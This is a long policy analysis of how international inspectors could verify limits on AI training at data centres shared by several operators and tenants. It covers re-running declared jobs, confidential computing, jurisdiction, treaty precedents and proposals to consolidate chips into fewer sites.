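Verifiers can test a declared job by repeating part of it. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest choosing two neighbouring checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. The verifier runs the declared code on the declared data, starting from the earlier checkpoint, and checks whether the result matches the later one. For inference, the verifier repeats a random sample of requests. Results can differ slightly even when the declaration is accurate, because they depend on the type of chip and on random hardware variation. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have done only limited experiments on detecting false training records.

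The companies and the verifier both need to trust the place where these private computations run. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster whose chips the verifier supplies and operates, while the company under inspection controls what information leaves the room. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre. *A system overview* proposes a system that is disconnected from outside networks, repeats each calculation on several independent machines, and releases only a result in an agreed format. The system's target cost is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

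Repeating a small sample of the tenants' computing to check it can take little capacity. Repeating a thousandth of the computing on Lab L's 31,000 H100-equivalents would take 31 H100-equivalents running continuously, or 93 if three independent groups each repeated the whole sample. One facility on Campus 1 could serve several tenants, as long as it erased its memory between checks.

Confidential computing moves more of the check onto the AI chips. The hardware runs an approved program on protected data and signs a certificate stating what it ran. This suits rented machines, because confidential computing is commonly used to protect a customer's data from its cloud provider. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia, Huawei and Google are among the companies that have introduced or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute has tested it for confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic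 and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

However, Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing the chips. They estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Lucid Computing is nevertheless developing software that runs inside a chip's protected environment and gives a yes-or-no answer about whether the chip is training a model, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

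Cryptographic proofs let inspectors check a computation without trusting the chips. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its research partners, proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, so proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to an operator's computing. Anthropic says such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). However, a proof that one reply was genuine would not show inspectors what the rest of the campus was doing.

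### Protecting the other tenants

An inspector visiting Firm F's racks may walk past its neighbours' cages and learn how much equipment they have or how they arrange it. The hosts could cover the other cages, escort the inspectors, and let them read only the serial numbers in their sample. *A system overview* notes that the inspected party may also ask for teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another. War on the Rocks warns that each additional assurance may reveal valuable information, while limiting exposure leaves more uncertainty. If the other cages stayed covered, for example, inspectors would have to estimate the contents from power readings.

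Sensors can also reveal information about tenants. A meter on a power line serving several cages records the combined activity of their tenants, including those not under inspection. Giving each tenant a separate sensor would keep their readings separate, and a local computer could analyse the readings and send the verifier only an alarm instead of the raw readings.

A monitoring device on the main connection to Operator B's building would record Lab L's traffic together with that of the 40 small customers. Cankaya and colleagues' design requires the operator to keep the data behind every hash and the keys to any encrypted traffic. Operator B could not do this for Lab L, which controls its own software and encryption on bare-metal machines. With separate devices for its machines, Lab L could keep its own records. The fibre from Operator A's building to Campus 2 would also need a device.

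Operator B's 40 small customers are harder to check because many would have no system for storing years of traffic. Operator B would have to store it for them, which would give it more of their private data than it needs to run the service. If these customers were instead exempt from traffic checks, inspectors would have to rely on power readings and allocation records for 7,000 H100-equivalents. Files on shared storage also need to be separated by customer, so that inspectors checking Lab L's training receive only that lab's checkpoints and data.

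### Idle and reassigned machines

Operators also have to declare idle time. When Kimpson left it out of the monitor's reference recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Operators could avoid these alarms by recording idle periods as a permitted activity. If machines will be out of use for weeks, inspectors could instead have the operator switch them off and seal them.

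Reassigning machines causes the same problem more often. Suppose Operator B moves 3,000 H100-equivalents from its shared cloud service to Lab L, as in the lease example. The monitor must be updated the same day to reflect the change in permitted work, or it may report Lab L's declared jobs as violations. Operator B's allocation records would therefore have to update the monitor automatically, and the verifier would have to sample those records as well.

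A mistake in the reference recordings can also make the monitor miss training. Kimpson suggests running a known training job to see whether the monitor detects it, but this reveals only some faulty references. At a shared site, the verifier would need to supervise new recordings whenever a tenant introduced a new kind of permitted work. In a cloud service with changing customers, this could be continuous.

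### Contracts that keep inspectors out

An operator may have no right to admit inspectors to a tenant's space. Operator C can open the hall, but its contract may allow it to enter Firm F's cage only for maintenance or emergencies. Similarly, Operator B may have promised Lab L not to disclose traffic records.

Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations, the government seeks consent for an inspection from the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge, and applies for a warrant if it does not get consent. At a shared data centre, these could be four different companies. A compute law should specify whose consent is enough to enter a hall, open a cage or copy a log, and what happens if one of the companies refuses.

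New leases could include a right of inspection and require each tenant to appoint someone who can open its cage and explain its workloads. Waiting for existing contracts to expire would take too long. CoreWeave's lease at Helios, for example, runs for 15 years from 2026. The law would therefore have to override terms that block an authorised inspection, while limiting what inspectors could see and keep.

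Contracts also promise nearly uninterrupted service. Digital Realty now aims to keep its data centres running 99.9999% of the time, which allows about 30 seconds of interruption a year, according to Hindustan Times. Installing an optical splitter for network monitoring normally means disconnecting a fibre, so the operator would have to install the splitters one link at a time while backup links carried the traffic, or before tenants moved in.

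If a check finds a discrepancy, the operator and tenant may blame each other or a technical fault. *A system overview* recommends agreeing in advance on a procedure in which they disclose more and more until the cause is clear. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider should normally notice a violation on its own machines before an international verifier does, so failing to report one could be a sign of complicity. Suspecting complicity would be reasonable if Operator B failed to report how many chips Lab L was renting, but much less so if Operator C failed to notice what a program was doing inside Firm F's locked cage.

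## Which state answers for a site owned, run and used from different countries?

If an operator and a tenant blame each other for a discrepancy, a national regulator can question both if it has jurisdiction over them. Campus 2 may have no such regulator. It is in State Y, Operator B is a State X company, and Lab L, whose home country the example has not specified, could come from a fourth country, State W. International agreements bind states, so a verifier who found 500 undeclared chips at Campus 2 would need to know which government had to explain them.

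### What each state can compel

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two grounds in international law for claiming authority over a data centre. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad. Several governments can therefore claim authority over the same data centre without any of them controlling it. Control depends on whether a state can enforce its orders, whether the company cooperates, and what agreements exist with other governments.

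State Y can send officials into the building, question Operator B's local staff, cut the power and seize the chips. It would have more trouble learning what the chips are computing, because Operator B may keep its allocation records in State X and Lab L controls nearly all the software. State Y may also be reluctant to offend a large investor.

State X can reach Operator B's directors, bank accounts and central records. It can order the company to hand over its records for Campus 2 or to suspend Lab L, and can fine the company if it refuses. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws requiring their companies to comply with government requests for data, wherever the data is stored. But State X cannot send inspectors across the border without State Y's consent. State Y could also forbid Operator B from handing over the records, in which case the company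 would break one country's law by obeying the other's.

The chip owner's state has a separate claim only if the owner and the operator are from different countries. Operator B owns the chips on Campus 2, so State X has this claim too. If an investment fund in another country owned them, that country could demand the purchase records and forbid a sale. Shutting the chips down would be harder, because the fund might have to enforce its contract with Operator B in State Y's courts.

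State W can demand Lab L's job logs and code, forbid a training run, and prosecute managers who go ahead with it. It is therefore best placed to find out what the chips are doing. But it may not know about Campus 2 unless Lab L reports it or another state shares Operator B's records.

The country that designs the chips has a different kind of influence, because it can refuse to supply more of them. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had GPU data.

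### A study of 775 projects outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues wanted to estimate how often a foreign government could claim authority over a data centre through the company that operates it. In mid-2024 they used a standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres or supercomputers. If Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They took their data from the news articles, government announcements and industry reports they found, rather than from Perplexity's summaries, and reviewed it by hand. The dataset covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of recorded investment.

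The study counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services, but not if it provided only money or hardware. It started from a list of well-known companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle from the United States and Huawei and Alibaba from China, then checked whether each was operating the project. Few projects published their chip counts, so the study used investment as a proxy for computing capacity.

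| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host country's own, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment. This figure seems to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Chinese companies outside China account for only 1% of the investment, so the foreign share should be about 49%.

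The study also estimates how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim authority over. It takes an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54% of capacity is in the United States, and adds the US-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76.

Using an AI share of 56% instead of 48% gives 80%. These estimates count every project without a known operator as non-American. If US companies ran all of them, the US share of foreign investment would be 84% and the first estimate would rise to 93%. But Richardson and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated the US share because public data on Chinese data centres is scarce. Their data also ends in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction.

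The definition of an operator is broad for this purpose. The starting list includes Equinix, which mainly runs colocation halls. A government that pressured such a company could obtain its contracts and power readings but, as with Operator C, might learn little about the tenants' machines.

Richardson and colleagues conclude that operators may give the United States its second most far-reaching way to influence AI development abroad, after export controls on semiconductor technology. Export controls mainly affect future deliveries, whereas operators can enforce rules on chips already in place. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims over sites run by US operators with the host countries. It would have no such claim to the 52% of foreign investment without a known US operator, which includes large projects in India, Taiwan, South Korea and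 South Africa. The study also shows that hosting a data centre does not guarantee a country control over it.

These conclusions are about where governments could make claims. The study does not examine whether operators obeyed their home governments or whether host countries objected, so it is weaker evidence about enforcement than about who runs the data centres.

### Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

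The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was studying how they did this legally. By November some Chinese companies were asking overseas data centres to reserve capacity for them because they feared tighter rules, and smaller AI companies were considering approaching providers in Southeast Asia. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* attributes these November reports to three unnamed people.

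The US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that Nvidia then told server makers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Sellers also warned cloud companies that they could not buy Nvidia's chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese customers. Nvidia had previously refused only buyers that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Cloud providers in Asia have 90 days to show that restricted companies cannot use controlled American hardware.

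The United States could thus influence data centres because their operators needed more chips, even though it did not host them and often had no claim to them through their operators or users. An operator that already had all the chips it wanted would have less reason to comply, although it might still fear American penalties. Other states can also resist, and China has threatened countermeasures. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* describes the halt in shipments as temporary.

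Congress could strengthen the legal basis for these controls by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times.

Even the nationality of a provider can be hard to establish. Hindustan Times reports that Singapore filings reviewed by Reuters show an Alibaba subsidiary had financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China. Financing a company is not the same as controlling it, so an agreement that relied on the operator's or owner's nationality would need to specify whether lenders count as operators or owners.

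### Missiles in other countries

A similar problem arose in arms control when one country kept weapons in another. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate two classes of missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* shows that some were in allied countries, which the treaty calls "basing countries". These countries were not parties to the treaty, so the United States needed their agreement before Soviet inspectors could visit its missiles there.

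The US Government's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* provided this consent. The United States, Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed it three days after the treaty. The United States remained "fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for its facilities in the five host countries. The hosts agreed to admit the inspectors and get them to a site within nine hours of the Soviet side naming it. They could still enforce their own laws, except where the agreement provided otherwise.

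The hosts also gained the right to object to inspectors with criminal records, help check the inspectors' equipment, and nominate members of the escort. The United States needed the hosts' agreement before it could accept changes to the treaty's inspection rules that directly affected them.

A similar agreement would suit Campus 2 if State Y were willing to admit inspectors but did not want to join the main AI agreement. State X would answer to the other members for the 8,000 H100-equivalents, and State Y would promise access. This would be less reliable than the missile arrangement because the US government commanded its own forces, whereas State X could give orders to Operator B only through its laws. Neither State X nor Operator B would know exactly what Lab L was computing.

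### Host and stationing states

Under the conventional forces treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, the inspected state is normally the one whose territory the inspectors are visiting. But if a site contains only equipment that a foreign state keeps there, that "stationing" state takes over the rights and duties of the inspected state. If several states have equipment at the site, each is responsible for its own. The host and stationing states must cooperate, and both normally provide escorts, but the stationing state is "fully responsible" for ensuring that its equipment complies with the treaty.

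If the AI agreement treated companies like the armed forces of their home states, State X would answer for Campus 2, because Operator B, a State X company, owns and runs every chip there. State Y would help escort the inspectors. In Operator C's hall on Campus 1, State Z would answer for Firm F's 1,000 H100-equivalents and State X for the other 2,000, assuming State X companies own them. State Z could send someone who knew what was in Firm F's cage.

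However, the protocol allows inspectors into premises used by another state only when that state's representative is with the escort. If a compute agreement copied this rule, State Z could keep the cage closed by sending nobody. The agreement could avoid this by setting a deadline, after which State X would have to open the cage itself.

The protocol also limits how much inspectors can concentrate on foreign forces. If a stationing state has 10% of the units on a host's territory, inspections of its units can make up no more than 10% of the routine inspections there. A similar rule for compute sites would protect Firm F from repeated inspections just because it is foreign, but would also give inspectors less freedom to follow up suspicions about foreign tenants.

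The updated treaty that NATO members refused to ratify generally required the host's "explicit consent" before another state could keep equipment limited by the treaty on its territory (the text is on the website of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or OSCE). State Y could similarly require a foreign operator to get a permit before installing a large cluster, so it would know about Campus 2 from the start.

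### Places under a state's jurisdiction or control

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses broader wording. In the OPCW's published text, a state must declare any chemical weapons it owns or possesses, as well as any "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control". Two states could therefore have to declare the same weapons, for example if one kept them at its military base in the other.

The convention requires the host state to report foreign weapons on its territory separately from its own. Under the OPCW's *A. Declarations*, it must also arrange with the other state for the full details to be submitted, or explain why it cannot. A compute register could also use separate entries, so that State Y could report Campus 2 without a verifier counting the campus's chips twice.

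Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that has a facility on another member's territory is responsible for its inspection, and the host must help. Inspectors must notify both states at the same time. These rules cover facilities "of a State Party". A private factory with a foreign owner normally falls under the host's jurisdiction, so the host is the inspected state. By that reasoning, State Y would answer for Campus 2 and State X for Firm F's cage. State X would answer for Campus 2 instead if State X's government ran it, for example as a military data centre.

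The convention also requires members to take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors into a facility they have in a non-member's territory, or into a place in their own territory that a non-member controls. A member that fails to provide access, for instance because the non-member refuses, must show that it took those measures.

### Host, operator or both?

An AI agreement could require the host state to declare all chips on its territory, require each chip operator's home state to declare that operator's chips, or require both. The table shows how many H100-equivalents would appear in at least one declaration if Operators A, B and C and the other colocation tenants were all State X companies and Firm F operated its own machines.

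| Who declares | All states are members | State Y is outside | State X is outside | State Z is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | 41,000 | 33,000 | 8,000 | 41,000 |
| Chip operator's state | 41,000 | 41,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Both | 41,000 | 41,000 | 9,000 | 41,000 |

The operator rule does best when State Y is outside, because State X still has to declare Campus 2. But inspectors need the host's permission to visit, so the first row also shows how many chips they could count on inspecting under any of the rules. If State Y is outside, State X can supply records for Campus 2 but cannot guarantee access.

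The host rule is harder to evade through paperwork alone. If Operator B moved its headquarters to a non-member state, an operator rule would no longer cover any of its 20,000 H100-equivalents, even if no chips moved. A rule based on the ultimate parent company would prevent some of this evasion, but a genuine change of ownership could still get around it. To escape a host rule, Operator B would have to move the chips, which is slower and easier to detect.

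If the host state and the operator's state both had to declare, a verifier could match their figures, as in the ledger of operators' and users' returns. The extra work would be modest if the second declaration were required only for chips with a foreign operator. In the example, these are the 8,000 chips on Campus 2 and Firm F's 1,000. State X is both the host and the operator's state for the other 32,000.

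With two declarations, each state could blame the other for an error, so the agreement would need to divide the duties. State Y could answer for the number of chips on Campus 2 and for the inspectors' access, since it controls the territory. State X could answer for Operator B's records and compliance. State X would provide access to Firm F's cage, and State Z would obtain the firm's records. The INF and conventional forces treaties gave more responsibility to the state that owned the weapons, but that state also commanded the forces that held them.

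Neither declaration would cover Lab L's use of the chips. If State W were a member, it would have to obtain Lab L's logs. If it were not, States X and Y could forbid Operator B from renting large clusters to Lab L unless Lab L agreed in its contract to provide the logs. This would work only while Lab L needed capacity in member states.

The hardest case for Campus 2 arises if State Y stays outside the agreement and refuses to admit inspectors. State X could order Operator B to provide serial numbers and allocation records, but nobody could check them against the racks. The campus's 8,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in under two days. A duty to make every effort, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would not be enough to rule out such a training run. The agreement could instead require State X to make Operator B either stop renting out the chips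 until inspectors are allowed in or move them to a member state. State Y could still prevent the move by seizing the chips.

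## Should capacity be moved into fewer sites that are easier to verify?

Ordering Operator B to move its chips out of State Y would be a last resort against one uncooperative host. Two proposals go further and would bring nearly all AI chips into a limited set of registered sites from the start, changing the industry to make inspection easier. The alternative is to leave the chips where they are and write rules that fit sites with several operators and tenants.

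### Consolidation in the draft agreement

Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to find every covered chip cluster (more than 16 H100-equivalents), list its contents and move it into a declared facility. The agreement's technical body could tell a state to use fewer facilities if there were too many to monitor. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

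Under consolidation, large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, as long as they accepted monitoring. Smaller groups of chips might have to move into a larger data centre, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation.

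To find the chips, states could require reports, check distributors' sales records and interview technicians who build data centres. Locating the large sites might take days or weeks. Moving chips could take longer because it might first require building space for them, and 120 days is very little time for that. For example, Crusoe's first building for Microsoft at Abilene was under development in 2026 and is not expected to have power until mid-2027.

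A state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, get the technical body's approval and let inspectors watch. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction. Without that rule, a state could report chips as scrapped and keep using them.

Groups of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer could stay outside the declared facilities, but their holders would not be allowed to link them into larger clusters or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring. States also would not be allowed to break up a larger cluster to escape the rule. For example, if two university departments had ten H100s each and a fast link joined the chips into one covered cluster, unplugging the link when the agreement took effect would not exempt them. The departments would probably have to move all 20 chips to a declared facility.

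The number of small holders who have to move depends on the training limit. At half of peak 8-bit speed, 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days but would need more than three years for 10²⁶.

Article VII provides for continuous monitoring inside declared facilities, using inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-runs of declared jobs. The technical body could also slow the links between chips so that the chips could run finished models but not train large ones. If the body could not confirm that chips were complying, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Military and intelligence facilities could have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors, though Scher and colleagues admit that other members might think this unfair.

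They also describe reaching the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The agreement itself could start with the largest data centres and add smaller ones later. That would give inspectors time to expand their work, but also give states more opportunity to hide chips.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A in July 2026. *AI 2040*, which announced the scenario, calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

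The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes its main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips, and move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each country sends auditors to the other's sites to check that the monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to develop.

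From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models in these data centres, under a ceiling that both countries raise together. They pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most capable humans and use the resulting systems to work on AI safety. Around 2040 the two governments hand some powers, including control of nuclear weapons, to AI systems they have come to trust.

Plan A estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly through the records of chipmakers and their customers. Smuggling makes this harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's total, so the total is about two million. To find 98.5% of those, investigators could miss no more than 30,000, so they would have to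 find about 95% of the smuggled chips even if they found every legal one. They could not do this from customer records alone, but they may be able to do it by also checking power use, because a smuggled chip in a large data centre uses as much power as any other.

The two proposals also differ on how much 1.5% of the chips going missing would matter. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the missing chips would be a violation from the first day. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, 30,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 12 hours.

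In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander lists duties under Plan A for chip factories, buyers, resellers and data centres, but none specifically for cloud tenants. Any data centre that trains AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and somebody would have to be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed. With bare-metal rental, only the tenant could supply most of this, so Operator A could meet its duties only if Lab L had duties too.

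Plan A's security rules would also make it hard for ordinary tenants to share a site with the most capable models. The rules would keep network links so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. For a one-terabyte model, the size Barnett gives for the largest open ones, a link that took 20 years would carry about 13 kilobits a second, slower than a dial-up modem. For a model 100 times larger, the link could carry only 1.3 megabits a second. Operator B's 40 small customers could not run normal cloud services over such a link, so they would need a separate hall with its own connection, or a different site.

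### The case for fewer sites

Each additional site adds a boundary that someone has to draw and check. Moving the 8,000 chips on Campus 2 to Campus 1 would leave one host state instead of two, so inspectors would no longer need State Y's permission. They also would not have to account for what travels over the fibre between the campuses.

Fewer sites would need fewer inspectors. Suppose two rival countries each kept one inspector on duty around the clock in every data centre. With 40-hour weeks, each building would need at least eight or nine people. CoreWeave's 43 data centres at the end of 2025 would need about 360 inspectors for some 850 megawatts of active power. The eight buildings at Abilene would need about 70 for a planned 1,200 megawatts. Larger buildings might need larger teams, but probably not five times as large.

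Keeping restricted and ordinary work apart also makes penalties easier to apply. If inspectors could not verify Lab L's work in Operator B's building, the draft agreement would require the chips used for that work to be switched off. If the small customers' machines shared power lines and network equipment with those chips, the shutdown could interrupt 40 businesses that had done nothing wrong. Operator B and its customers would have good reason to fight the order, and a regulator might hesitate to issue it.

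Moving capacity into fewer sites would shorten the list of sites to verify, but it would not by itself reduce the number of tenants. The research organisation interface finds, in a policy brief on Europe's planned AI gigafactories, that only leading AI laboratories generate workloads large enough to fill such sites alone. Europe has one such laboratory, Mistral, so interface recommends that each gigafactory serve a mix of companies, start-ups and universities. A few very large shared sites would leave verifiers with the same problem as Campus 1 on a larger scale.

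### Cost, leases and latency

No one appears to have published an estimate of what it would cost to move existing AI capacity into fewer sites. Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules might raise chip prices by a few percent, but he doesn't say how much of that would pay for relocation. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the cost of the first verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, which covers the equipment for checking chips but not new buildings to house them.

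The price of new buildings gives a rough idea of what consolidation would cost. The joint venture for Abilene put $15 billion into 1.2 gigawatts, or $12.5 million per megawatt, apparently without the chips. At that rate, new space for Campus 2's 11 megawatts would cost about $140 million, more than half the mid-2025 price of the 8,000 H100s themselves. Moving costs, compensation and lost working time would add to this. Lab L rents all 8,000 chips on Campus 2, so it would lose about 5.8 million H100-hours if the move interrupted its work for a month.

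The worldwide cost would depend on how many chips had to move. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare. If so, rehousing the remaining 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in existence in January 2026 would take about 210 megawatts and $2.6 billion, which is small for this industry. Closing mid-sized sites such as Campus 2 as well would quickly make the cost much higher.

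Leases would add to the cost of closing sites. CoreWeave's 15-year lease at Helios gives Galaxy a steady income, which lenders may have counted on. If a government closed the site, it would have to decide who bore the loss. The closure would also leave behind substations and cooling plant that would be hard to move.

Distance is a smaller problem for most AI work. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres through fibre and back. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's reply would hardly notice that delay, and a training run does not depend on how far away its users are. A factory robot that needs an answer within 20 milliseconds could not use a site that far away, but it might need only a small local cluster. Some of these local clusters would exceed a limit of 16 H100-equivalents and would have to stay where they are as declared sites.

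The need to consolidate may also be temporary. Scher and colleagues say centralisation might be unnecessary if chips could report securely on their own use. They cite Aarne and colleagues (2024), who estimated that developing a good version of this technology would take two to five years, and they think technicians could then retrofit existing chips in another one or two years. If new halls took two years to build, a government might finish moving its chips only a few years before secure reporting made the move unnecessary. That favours moving small holdings into existing space over building new campuses for verification.

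### Sovereignty, power and exposure to attack

A country that gives up its data centres depends on others for computing. If Campus 2 closed, State Y would lose the investment, the tax revenue and its power to inspect or seize the chips, and State X could later cut off State Y's companies. The draft agreement reduces this problem by having each state consolidate chips within its own jurisdiction. But a small country with only a few clusters might still have to choose between running a declared site too small to be efficient and renting computing abroad.

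The two leading powers, the United States and China, would also control much of the system. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, they are the first members of the executive council, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. In Plan A, chips would eventually carry software that lets either country halt their work. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make computing visible to governments but has no procedures for deciding what to do next. The unresolved questions Friedman raises in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* include who would inspect infrastructure with military links and who would keep the technological lead.

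Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse centralised infrastructure, but argue that the present race is far more dangerous because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That is a reason to limit AI development, but it doesn't show how many sites there should be. If monitoring worked equally well in the existing data centres, a state could enforce the limit without centralising capacity further.

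Fewer sites are also easier to attack. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since other countries could disable the chips of a state that broke the agreement, and the threat might deter violations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would authorise sabotage, seizure and military action against AI hardware as a last resort. A government that expected such an attack might prefer to keep its chips dispersed. Terrorists, fires and power failures could also do more damage at a single large site, including to tenants with no connection to a dispute.

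Consolidation could also help a cheating host. If Campus 2's chips moved to Campus 1, State X could expel the inspectors and hold all 41,000 H100-equivalents instead of 33,000. Having the chips on one campus would make it easier to connect them in a single network for a large training run. Other states would at least know where to look, but might have only days to respond.

### Is this mass surveillance?

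Several readers of Plan A told Alexander that its chip rules were an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, he compares the chip rules to American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can search. These rules cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but he sees no sign that they have turned the country into a surveillance state. He expects the chip rules to be easier to impose because there are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and they belong to bigger companies.

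Alexander also argues that the rules would not reach ordinary people's devices. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a laptop does not contain one. Plan A estimates that training a leading model on consumer hardware would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise secretly. If production of consumer devices approached twice its current level, governments might have to limit it or require chips that cannot train AI. He concedes that Plan A would restrict freedom in one way, by banning the training of new open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) after 2030.

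The comparison works well for factories, large buyers and data-centre owners, because a public register of sites reveals little about anyone's private life. It works less well for tenants. A verifier's records could show which companies used how much computing, when, and perhaps with what code, whereas a pharmacy's record of a sale does not let inspectors examine what the customer does at home. Most of Operator B's 40 small customers have nothing to do with the rule's purpose. American drug law also gives no foreign government the power to close a pharmacy, but Plan A would let China halt American chips and the United States halt Chinese ones.

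The search for chips would be more intrusive if the threshold were lower. Finding sites with 10,000 H100s would mostly involve power companies and large landlords. A search for groups of 17 could extend to universities, small firms and private buildings, with police investigations where officials suspected concealment. The objection about surveillance is therefore stronger against the draft agreement's threshold than against a register of large data centres.

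### Moving less

Less drastic changes could bring some of the same benefits. This table compares them with closing Campus 2:

| Change | H100-equivalents that would move | Who would have to move |
|---|---|---|
| Close Campus 2 and use Campus 1 | 8,000 | Lab L and Operator B's machines |
| Give Lab L its own hall in Operator B's building | 0 to 5,000 | Lab L or some of the small customers |
| Put inspection rights in all contracts | 0 | Nobody |
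| License only Operators A and B | 3,000 | Firm F and Operator C's other tenants |

A separate hall for large AI workloads would have its own entrance, power meter and network connection. Inspectors could monitor Lab L's 5,000 chips there without collecting the small customers' data, and could switch those chips off without affecting anyone else. Operator B rents out its machines, so it might not need to move any. It could assign Lab L the machines in one hall and copy the other customers' data to another, if both halls had enough suitable chips. Operator C can't do this because its tenants own their machines, so separating Firm F would mean moving 1,000 chips to another room.

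Scher and colleagues ask states to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers in declared facilities, but say this is not strictly necessary and might be more trouble than monitoring a mixed building. The same applies to separating large AI users from small ones. Operator B earns more if it can rent any free machine to any customer. If Lab L gave up 1,000 of its 5,000 chips, those chips would sit idle in the restricted hall until inspectors approved a new use or Lab L took them back. A rule could limit this cost by requiring separate halls only for customers above a set size, such as 2,000 H100-equivalents at one site.

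Lease clauses could give inspectors access without moving capacity. A useful clause would let authorised inspectors enter the tenant's space at short notice, read serial numbers and copy specified logs. It would also set out who pays if an inspection interrupts the service, and require the tenant to include the same terms in any sublease. The sublease requirement matters at a site like Helios, where the landlord's contract with CoreWeave does not bind CoreWeave's customers. In the example, Operator B could cover all 40 small customers by changing its standard terms, but Operators A and B would each have to negotiate with Lab L.

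A contract alone would be weak protection, because the landlord would have to enforce it. If Lab L refused to admit inspectors, Operator A's main remedy would be to end the lease and lose its only customer. The law should therefore let the regulator enforce the clause directly. For existing leases that keep inspectors out, lawmakers could borrow from the whistleblower rules in *If Anyone Builds It*, which void contract terms that prevent people from reporting violations.

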